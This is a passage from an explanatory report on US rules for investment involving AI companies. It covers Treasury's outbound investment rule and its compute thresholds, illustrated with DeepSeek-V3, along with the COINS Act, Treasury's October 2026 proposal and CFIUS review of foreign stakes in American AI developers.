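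Covington warns in the alert's opening summary that foreign funds will probably have to exclude all American investors or give up covered deals. Later in the alert, however, it describes exceptions that allow some American investment. An American may commit up to $2 million to a fund as a limited partner (a passive investor) without any assurance from the fund, and may commit more if the fund promises not to use that money for covered deals. The firm doubts that funds could easily keep such promises, since they would have to investigate each target before knowing whose money they could spend.

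### The AI thresholds and DeepSeek-V3

Treasury sorted Chinese AI developers by how much computing power they use in training and by what their systems are for. A developer that meets any one of these conditions is subject to the limits on US investment.

| | Ban | Notice to Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25, or more than 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 |
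| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The system is designed exclusively for it, or the developer intends it | The system is designed for it but falls outside the ban |
| Other uses | None | The developer intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |

The investment ban covers a small model for aiming drones no matter how little computing power was used to train it. Whether it covers a general chatbot usually depends on the number of training operations.

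DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how an investor might make the estimate. A standard approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The estimate is:

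6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek also reports about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. Dividing the estimate by that time gives roughly 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which is plausible for the Nvidia H800s DeepSeek used.

The result is about 33 times the notice threshold and a third of the ban threshold. If V3 were the only model considered, an American buying a private stake in DeepSeek would have had to notify Treasury but could have invested, provided that DeepSeek did not intend the model for a banned use. An investor who used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would have got 6 × 10^25 and wrongly concluded that the investment was illegal. The formula omits some operations and later fine-tuning, but these would have to triple the total to reach the ban threshold.

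The rule counts operations without multiplying them by bit length, unlike the total processing performance (TPP) measure for chips. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which takes less chip time, but each operation still counts in full. The ban threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights.

Many Chinese companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. Treasury explained that a company "develops" a model only if it designs or substantively modifies it, for example by removing its safeguards. A Chinese bank that fine-tunes V3 for its own staff would not usually become a covered foreign person, but a start-up that sells a heavily modified version might.

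Treasury based the chip provisions on the export controls, but not consistently. The ban on investing in designers of advanced chips refers to ECCN 3A090.a, so it changes whenever BIS changes that entry. For DRAM, Treasury instead copied the 18-nanometre test into the rule. BIS replaced that test in December 2024, so the two regimes already defined advanced memory differently when the outbound rule took effect a month later.

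### Four hard cases

The alert is sharpest on questions that companies had put to Treasury before the final rule, including one about travel. Because "US person" includes anyone in the United States, a German chief executive who approves a banned deal from a New York hotel may personally violate the rule. Treasury replied that a foreigner in transit wanting to make such a deal was "not likely to be a frequent occurrence" and that planning could deal with it. Covington called this "hand-waving" and pointed out that executives often visit to meet clients, advisers and their own American branches. Covington's argument is stronger, because Treasury answered mainly about people passing through, while the definition also covers someone who stays for a week of meetings. An executive who has been warned can recuse himself or wait until he is home.

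Expanding an existing Chinese operation is harder to plan for. The proposed rule covered investments that led a Chinese entity into a covered activity "where it was not previously engaged". Companies asked whether a factory that makes chips from one gallium compound would be starting a new activity if it began using a second compound. Treasury deleted the quoted phrase without answering the question. The rule could therefore cover expanding an activity the factory already performs, but the exception for subsidiaries still exempts work the factory was doing before January 2025.

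Treasury's comments also suggested that a parent company could make a covered investment just by sending money for new covered work. Covington objected that the definition requires a purchase, lease or development of operations or assets, and that Treasury itself had explained "development" as building out, expanding or retrofitting facilities or land. Covington's reading of the text is a good one, but the firm still advised caution about such transfers.

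Treasury declined to define "joint venture". It pointed to the ordinary meaning, in which two parties contribute capital or assets and share profits and losses, and added that a licence or a sale of goods would not "ordinarily" qualify. An American laboratory that licenses a model to a Chinese company for a flat fee is therefore probably not forming a joint venture. It is much less clear whether the two companies form one if they contribute engineers and data to a product and split what it earns. Covington's complaint that Treasury kept too much discretion applies mostly to the second kind of deal.

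The rule also covers "indirect" transactions, and Treasury gave the example of an American who owns an offshore vehicle that buys into a covered company. Covington could not see what loophole this closed, because the duties concerning controlled foreign companies would already apply. One possible loophole is a vehicle owned equally by three Americans, none of whom would control it or directly hold shares in the Chinese company. Treasury's example did not cover this case, and a year later Covington still listed "indirect" among the rule's unresolved ambiguities.

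### Manus and the first penalty

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that sells an AI agent, was an early test of these limits. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in April 2025, and Treasury reportedly contacted the firm about the deal, according to Foreign Investment Watch (2025). Proskauer's *Treasury's Latest Moves* (2025) also describes the review. The case raised the questions of whether Manus was a Chinese company and what it means to "develop" an AI system, since Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models.

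Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that Treasury struggled to justify the review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. The review had led to no penalty by July 2026, when Treasury issued its first penalty under the rule, to a different investor. The lack of a penalty does not show whether Treasury cleared the deal. China later blocked Meta's purchase of Manus and then tightened its own outbound investment rules from 1 July, according to FinanceAsia's *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*.

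Treasury imposed the first penalty on Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) explains that a Chinese fund Amidi controlled had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was legal, but Amidi failed to notify Treasury. The $200,000 fine was more than twice the investment and a little over half the maximum penalty Covington had cited in 2024. The case also supports the firm's warning that companies need to monitor their foreign subsidiaries.

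The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). It is hard to tell from that number how much investment the rule has prevented, because the number of deals that investors abandoned or failed to report is unknown.

### The COINS Act

The rule rested on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gave the programme a basis in statute. After the House passed the bill, Covington (2025) told clients in an alert that the Act would "modestly expand" the existing rule.

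The Act adds Russia, North Korea, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela as countries of concern alongside China, and adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the listed sectors. Covington expected adding these countries to have little effect, since sanctions already keep most American investors out. Treasury has since left Venezuela off its proposed list. The Act covered Venezuela only while it remained under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

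The firm paid more attention to a change in who counts as a covered foreign person. The Act includes foreign companies "subject to the direction or control" of a Chinese entity, but does not define the phrase. In Covington's example, a Chinese company owns 15 percent of a chipmaker and has one seat on its board. Those facts alone do not make the chipmaker a covered foreign person under the current rule, but the Act would require an American investor to consider how much influence the Chinese shareholder has in practice. The firm feared that Treasury would choose a flexible standard, such as the one CFIUS uses for control, rather than a fixed percentage.

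Two other provisions could make compliance easier. Treasury is to publish a database of covered foreign persons, but it will be incomplete by design, so an investor can't treat a company's absence from it as clearance. Investors will also be able to ask Treasury for advisory opinions. Covington considered the lack of guidance its clients' greatest difficulty, and complained that Treasury had answered no new questions publicly since May. Treasury published seven more answers on 23 December, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026).

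Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) agrees with Covington that the Act "largely adopts" the existing restrictions. But according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*, the Act also replaces the 50 percent financial tests with a test of whether covered foreign persons own at least 50 percent of the company, a change Covington does not mention. The Singapore holding company with 55 percent of its revenue from China would then no longer be covered, unless Chinese persons owned or directed it. If that reading is right, the new definition is narrower than the old one in one respect, though Covington described it only as broader.

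### Treasury's October 2026 proposal

The Act gave Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new regulations. Treasury published a proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The current rule stays in force in the meantime.

The proposal drops the AI thresholds and bans investment in covered foreign persons that develop any AI system, which the administration now calls a "super intelligence system". A stake in the developer of DeepSeek-V3 and Amidi's investment in Noematrix would both move from requiring notice to being banned. The current rule does not cover a start-up whose model took 10^22 operations and has no listed use, but the proposal would ban investment in it.

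Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. A compute threshold becomes less useful over time, and it can miss a capable model that took little computing power to train. But it also exempts harmless businesses, while the new definition covers almost anything that runs on a model, including agent software and self-driving cars.

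Treasury also added biotechnology, using its power to extend the list of sectors. Covington's alert had not mentioned this power. Deals that would otherwise require only notice to Treasury would become illegal if the target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba is on that list, so an American company could be licensed to sell it H200 chips while the law barred Americans from making a private investment in its chip design business.

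The proposal's "direction or control" test is whether a Chinese person can direct a company's management through votes, by contract "or otherwise". The current rule already applies similar wording to the Chinese government, and Treasury would extend it to any Chinese company or citizen. This is the kind of flexible standard Covington feared. In its chipmaker example, a 15 percent stake and one board seat would probably not meet the test, but a side agreement that let the Chinese shareholder choose the chief executive might. The proposal would also worsen the problem of the travelling executive, because US persons at foreign companies would have to tell Treasury about notifiable deals they direct, as well as staying out of banned ones.

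Lawyers disagree about how large a change this is. Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) refers to "modest changes" in scope, while WilmerHale titled its paper *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). For AI, WilmerHale's description is more accurate. Covington's "modestly" fairly described a statute that left the technical limits to Treasury, and the firm said the rulemaking would determine how much changed. But it expected the most important practical changes to be the control test, the advisory opinions and the database, and a client who planned around those would not have been ready for a complete ban on AI investments.

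*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, in support of such screening. He argues that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. Two days after the proposal's release, China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to drop it, according to *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (The News International, 2026).

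### Pressure on allies

If only Americans face these limits, a Chinese start-up can raise the same money in London or Tokyo. Covington predicted in 2024 that Washington would press allies to adopt similar rules. As an incentive, Treasury had exempted certain transactions involving countries with adequate controls of their own, though it had not designated any such countries when the firm published its alert.

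The European Union has moved some way in this direction. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' foreign deals since 2021 in chips, AI and quantum technology. The recommendation was limited to gathering information and included no bans. The Commission had begun work on outbound investment before Treasury finished its rule, so American pressure can't be the whole explanation. In August 2025 a joint US-EU trade statement included a promise to cooperate on outbound investment reviews, which fits the firm's prediction more closely.

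The October proposal gives Washington a stronger reason to press its partners to align their investment screening with its own. Rhodium Group notes Treasury's concern that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese biotechnology while European rivals kept it, and expects the administration to use its trade deals to secure that alignment.

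## Government review of foreign investment in US AI companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in the country, from allies as well as rivals, while the outbound investment rule covers American investment in China. Nine agencies and White House offices sit on the committee, which the Treasury chairs. The committee can clear a deal, clear it with conditions (a "mitigation agreement") or refer it to the president, who alone can prohibit it.

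### What CFIUS can review

Part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines most of CFIUS's jurisdiction. CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business does. Control means the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", even if the investor never uses it, and there is no minimum shareholding. A 15 percent shareholder with a contractual right to dismiss the chief executive may have control, but a purely passive investor with 10 percent or less does not.

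Under a 2018 statute, CFIUS can also review some smaller stakes in businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so only if the investor gains a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

An AI company can fall into this group because of its data, for example if it keeps identifiable health or location records on more than a million people. Whether a company has critical technology depends largely on export classification. Critical technology includes items that BIS controls for regional stability, such as chips under ECCN 3A090. Until November 2026 it also formally included the weights of the largest closed AI models, because the AI Diffusion Rule had put them on the control list. When BIS deleted that entry,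 it also removed one of CFIUS's grounds for reviewing small stakes in AI laboratories.

### When investors must file

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", meaning CFIUS will not normally reopen it. If they don't file, CFIUS can start a review itself, even years after the deal closes. Companies can submit either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which leads to a 45-day review and often an investigation of up to 45 more days.

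Subject to some exceptions, parties must file at least 30 days before completion if either of these applies:

- a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of an investor that is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data;
- the investor is gaining control or one of the special rights above, and the business has critical technology that would need a US licence for export to that investor.

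For the licence test, the parties treat the investor as the customer and ignore most licence exceptions. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore but generally not to Germany. A Singaporean company taking a board seat at an American designer of those chips must therefore file, but the chips alone do not require a German company to do so. While the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, a literal reading would have required the German company to file too.

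### The largest possible lead

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for a "relative" advantage in key technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues (2023) quoted him in *Will 2023 Be an Inflection Point in National Security Regulation?* to explain the 2022 chip controls, a new executive order on CFIUS and the plans for outbound investment limits. A foreign stake in an older technology may be harmless if the aim is to stay a generation ahead, but almost any help to a rival works against keeping the largest possible lead. The executive order told CFIUS to consider technological leadership, among other risks, but did not change which deals it could review.

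The Covington lawyers estimated that companies had filed at least 280 notices in 2022, and the official count was later reported as 286. They also expected a growing caseload to strain CFIUS in 2023, but total filings fell from 440 in 2022 to 325 in 2024.

In May, Covington (2023) issued an alert about two new answers on CFIUS's website. In one, CFIUS confirmed that it could demand details of every investor behind a fund, including limited partners. It had often accepted summary information from well-known funds in allied countries, or asked for no details about partners with less than 5 percent. Now it might ask for each partner's identity, share of the money, government ownership and side agreements, even if the fund had promised confidentiality. Funds have only three days to answer questions during a review, or two for a declaration, so Covington advised them to warn their partners before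 filing.

The other answer concerned deals done in stages, in which a start-up might take a foreign investor's money at once for passive shares and add a board seat after CFIUS approved it. CFIUS now said the filing deadline ran from the first transfer of shares. Covington objected that Treasury had explained the rule differently in 2020, and that start-ups with critical technology would find it harder to raise money quickly. The regulation defines completion as the earliest date on which "any ownership interest" changes hands, so its text supports CFIUS more than the alert suggests. The firm's strongest example is an investor who buys 4.9 percent and is promised a board seat only if the company meets certain targets. If the company misses them, the parties would have had to file over a right the investor never received. The alert put the maximum penalty at $250,000 or the value of the deal.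 Treasury has since raised the fixed amount to $5 million, and the greater figure applies.

### The America First Investment Policy

President Trump's memorandum of 21 February 2025 aimed to make investment easier for allies and harder for China. According to *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025), Trump wanted an open investment environment so that companies would build AI in the United States, with a fast track for allied investors and quicker environmental reviews for investments above $1 billion. He also wanted CFIUS to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American AI talent and operations.

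Covington's *Trump Administration Issues America First Investment Policy* (2025) describes the approach to China as "block rather than mitigate". CFIUS might once have let a Chinese company buy an American software firm on the condition that only Americans could see the firm's data. Under the new policy, a deal that raised any national security concern would probably be prohibited. CFIUS would relax its conditions for investors from allied countries in proportion to their "verifiable distance" from China.

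The memorandum also equated economic security with national security. Covington recalled that in the 2010s American officials had lectured allies against doing this, because they saw "economic security" as code for protectionism. Covington said CFIUS could create a fast track under existing law, but only Congress could give it power over all greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds a new business instead of buying one.

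In *‘America First Investment Policy’ Aims To Reshape CFIUS and ‘Reverse CFIUS’*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2025) saw no "sweeping break" between the America First Investment Policy and Biden's policies. They are largely right about investors from allied countries, because CFIUS already looked informally at those investors' ties to China. Refusing to negotiate conditions with Chinese buyers would be a larger change.

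### A sovereign fund, a Chinese partner and a data centre

Suppose a fund wholly owned by Norway's government buys 10 percent of an American AI developer and gets a board seat. The fund probably lacks control, so CFIUS can review the deal only if the developer has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. If the developer holds health records on two million people, CFIUS has jurisdiction, but the parties need not file unless the developer also has technology that requires an export licence for Norway. If the fund instead acquired 25 percent of the votes, filing would be mandatory because a government owns the fund. Without the board seat or other special rights, the 10 percent stake would be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are exempt from review of such minority stakes, but not of deals that give them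 control.

Now suppose the fund invests through a partnership it manages, and a Chinese insurer supplies a tenth of the money as a limited partner. This alone does not make filing mandatory, because the licence test for partnerships depends on who owns the general partner. But CFIUS can ask for the insurer's name and its agreements with the fund. If the insurer is entitled to the developer's technical information, CFIUS may be able to review its indirect stake separately. The fund could also lose its place on the fast track, which Pillsbury describes as open to sovereign funds that avoid partnering with US adversaries.

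A foreign company that buys land and builds a new data centre is not acquiring a US business, so Part 800 does not cover the project. Separate rules in Part 802 let CFIUS review purchases and leases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites. If the company instead buys an existing data centre with staff and customers, CFIUS can review the deal as the acquisition of a US business. Trump's memorandum proposed to close this gap between the treatment of new and existing data centres.

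CFIUS reviews of AI deals rarely become public because the committee must keep filings confidential. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund backed by Saudi Aramco, to sell its stake in Rain AI, a Californian start-up designing AI chips. CFIUS has not publicly confirmed the report. The fund had invested in 2022, so if the report is right, the government can force investors from friendly countries to sell even minority stakes after a deal has closed.

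### The July 2025 advice

A little over four months after the memorandum, Fagan, Barker and Williams (2025), in *How Trump's Trade Policies Are Shaping Foreign Investment*, described how CFIUS was applying it. Treasury had announced a fast-track pilot for "known investors" that May. These investors would give CFIUS information about themselves through a portal in advance, to save time when they filed a deal. The Covington lawyers expected Treasury to admit somewhere between a handful and a dozen investors, probably including sovereign funds from allied countries. They expected it to choose based on how often investors filed, their record of approvals and perhaps geographic diversity.

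They also reported that CFIUS was putting less effort into finding violations and more into finishing reviews. They argued that the emphasis on enforcement under Biden had sometimes slowed ordinary cases. Lawyers who defend companies in enforcement actions could be expected to take this view, but the figures for 2025 partly support it. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that compliance visits fell by nearly half and that CFIUS disclosed no fines. Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* also reports fewer inquiries into unfiled deals.

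| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Declarations after which CFIUS asked for a full notice | 17 | 36 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Official inquiries into unfiled deals | 76 | 62 |
| Filings CFIUS requested after such inquiries | 12 | 9 |

Evidence of faster reviews is weaker. CFIUS asked for a full notice after 26 percent of declarations in 2025, up from 15 percent, and opened investigations into 114 of the 207 notices, close to the usual share. Government funding lapses also suspended review deadlines for more than 120 days in total. The Treasury Department's press release, *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*, says CFIUS cleared 67 percent of distinct transactions in the first stage. The annual report applies that percentage to "all covered transactions", but by its own counts the share of filings could be at most about 52 percent. The press release's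 wording must be correct, since it counts a refiled deal only once.

CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 notices, or 12 percent. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026), the decline in its use of conditions began before Trump's policy, so the policy can't explain all of it.

It was unclear how the government would treat small, passive Chinese stakes. Trump had promised to welcome passive investment from everyone, but also to use "all necessary legal instruments" to keep Chinese investors out of American technology. Fagan and colleagues called the ambiguity deliberate and traced it to a split between officials who wanted to decouple from China and others who wanted its capital. Crowell's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy* (2025) notes that passive stakes are already largely exempt from CFIUS review. A Chinese fund with 3 percent of an AI laboratory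 and no special rights would usually be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, so banning such a stake would require another legal basis, such as emergency economic powers.

The Covington lawyers also warned that White House attention to high-profile deals can bring demands unrelated to security, though a large investment from an allied country in data centres or AI may also win political support and quicker approval. Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, on which Covington advised the American company, is an example of the risk. Biden blocked it in January 2025, and Trump allowed it that June after the government obtained a "golden share" with vetoes over matters such as moving the headquarters.

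The article ends with five recommendations:

- plan early for the security concerns a deal might raise and how to present it;
- if the investor is from an allied country, document and improve security practices, including cybersecurity and supply chain checks, to prepare for the fast track;
- consider a joint venture or minority stake instead of a full acquisition;
- assess the political risk of a high-profile deal alongside the CFIUS analysis;
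- leave room in the deal's structure for changes in policy.

Most of this is sensible but general. The advice on minority stakes needs the most care, because a smaller stake with a board seat may still fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction and require a filing. The advice on security practices may matter less for the fast track than the article implied. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the criteria Treasury proposed in February 2026 focus on an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties and adversary countries, and are not formally limited to investors from named allies. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), an investor would need three distinct filings in three years and would still have no guarantee of approval. A fund making its first American AI investment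 could not meet that test, however good its cybersecurity.

CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* reports that Treasury began the pilot in mid-2025 with a few unnamed investors, chosen for geographic diversity and how often they file, much as the Covington lawyers had expected. Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reports that the programme was still a pilot in September 2026, when a US official expected it to open early in 2027.

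### The "bigger-yard" forecast

Biden's officials had described their policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Fagan and colleagues predicted that Trump would move to a "bigger-yard approach", which they defined as treating more kinds of transactions as national security concerns. The forecast was fairly safe because the February memorandum had already proposed outbound limits on more sectors, and Covington had used the same phrase to describe that proposal.

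The forecast has held up well for outbound investment. The COINS Act expanded the restrictions, and Treasury's October 2026 proposal would expand them further. Rhodium Group sees the proposal as evidence that technology competition will set "hard limits" on Trump's deal-making with China.

BIS extended its export controls to remote access to chips, but suspended the Affiliates Rule and dropped the general licence requirement for model weights. BIS also eased chip licensing for China. This doesn't contradict the forecast as the firm defined it, because H200 sales still need a licence.

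Public figures do not show whether CFIUS has stopped negotiating with Chinese buyers, because they do not break down clearances and conditions by country. In 2025, Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display systems, which fits a policy of blocking. Yet Chinese investors still filed 33 notices that year, more than investors from any other country, although investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when CFIUS counted each deal only once.
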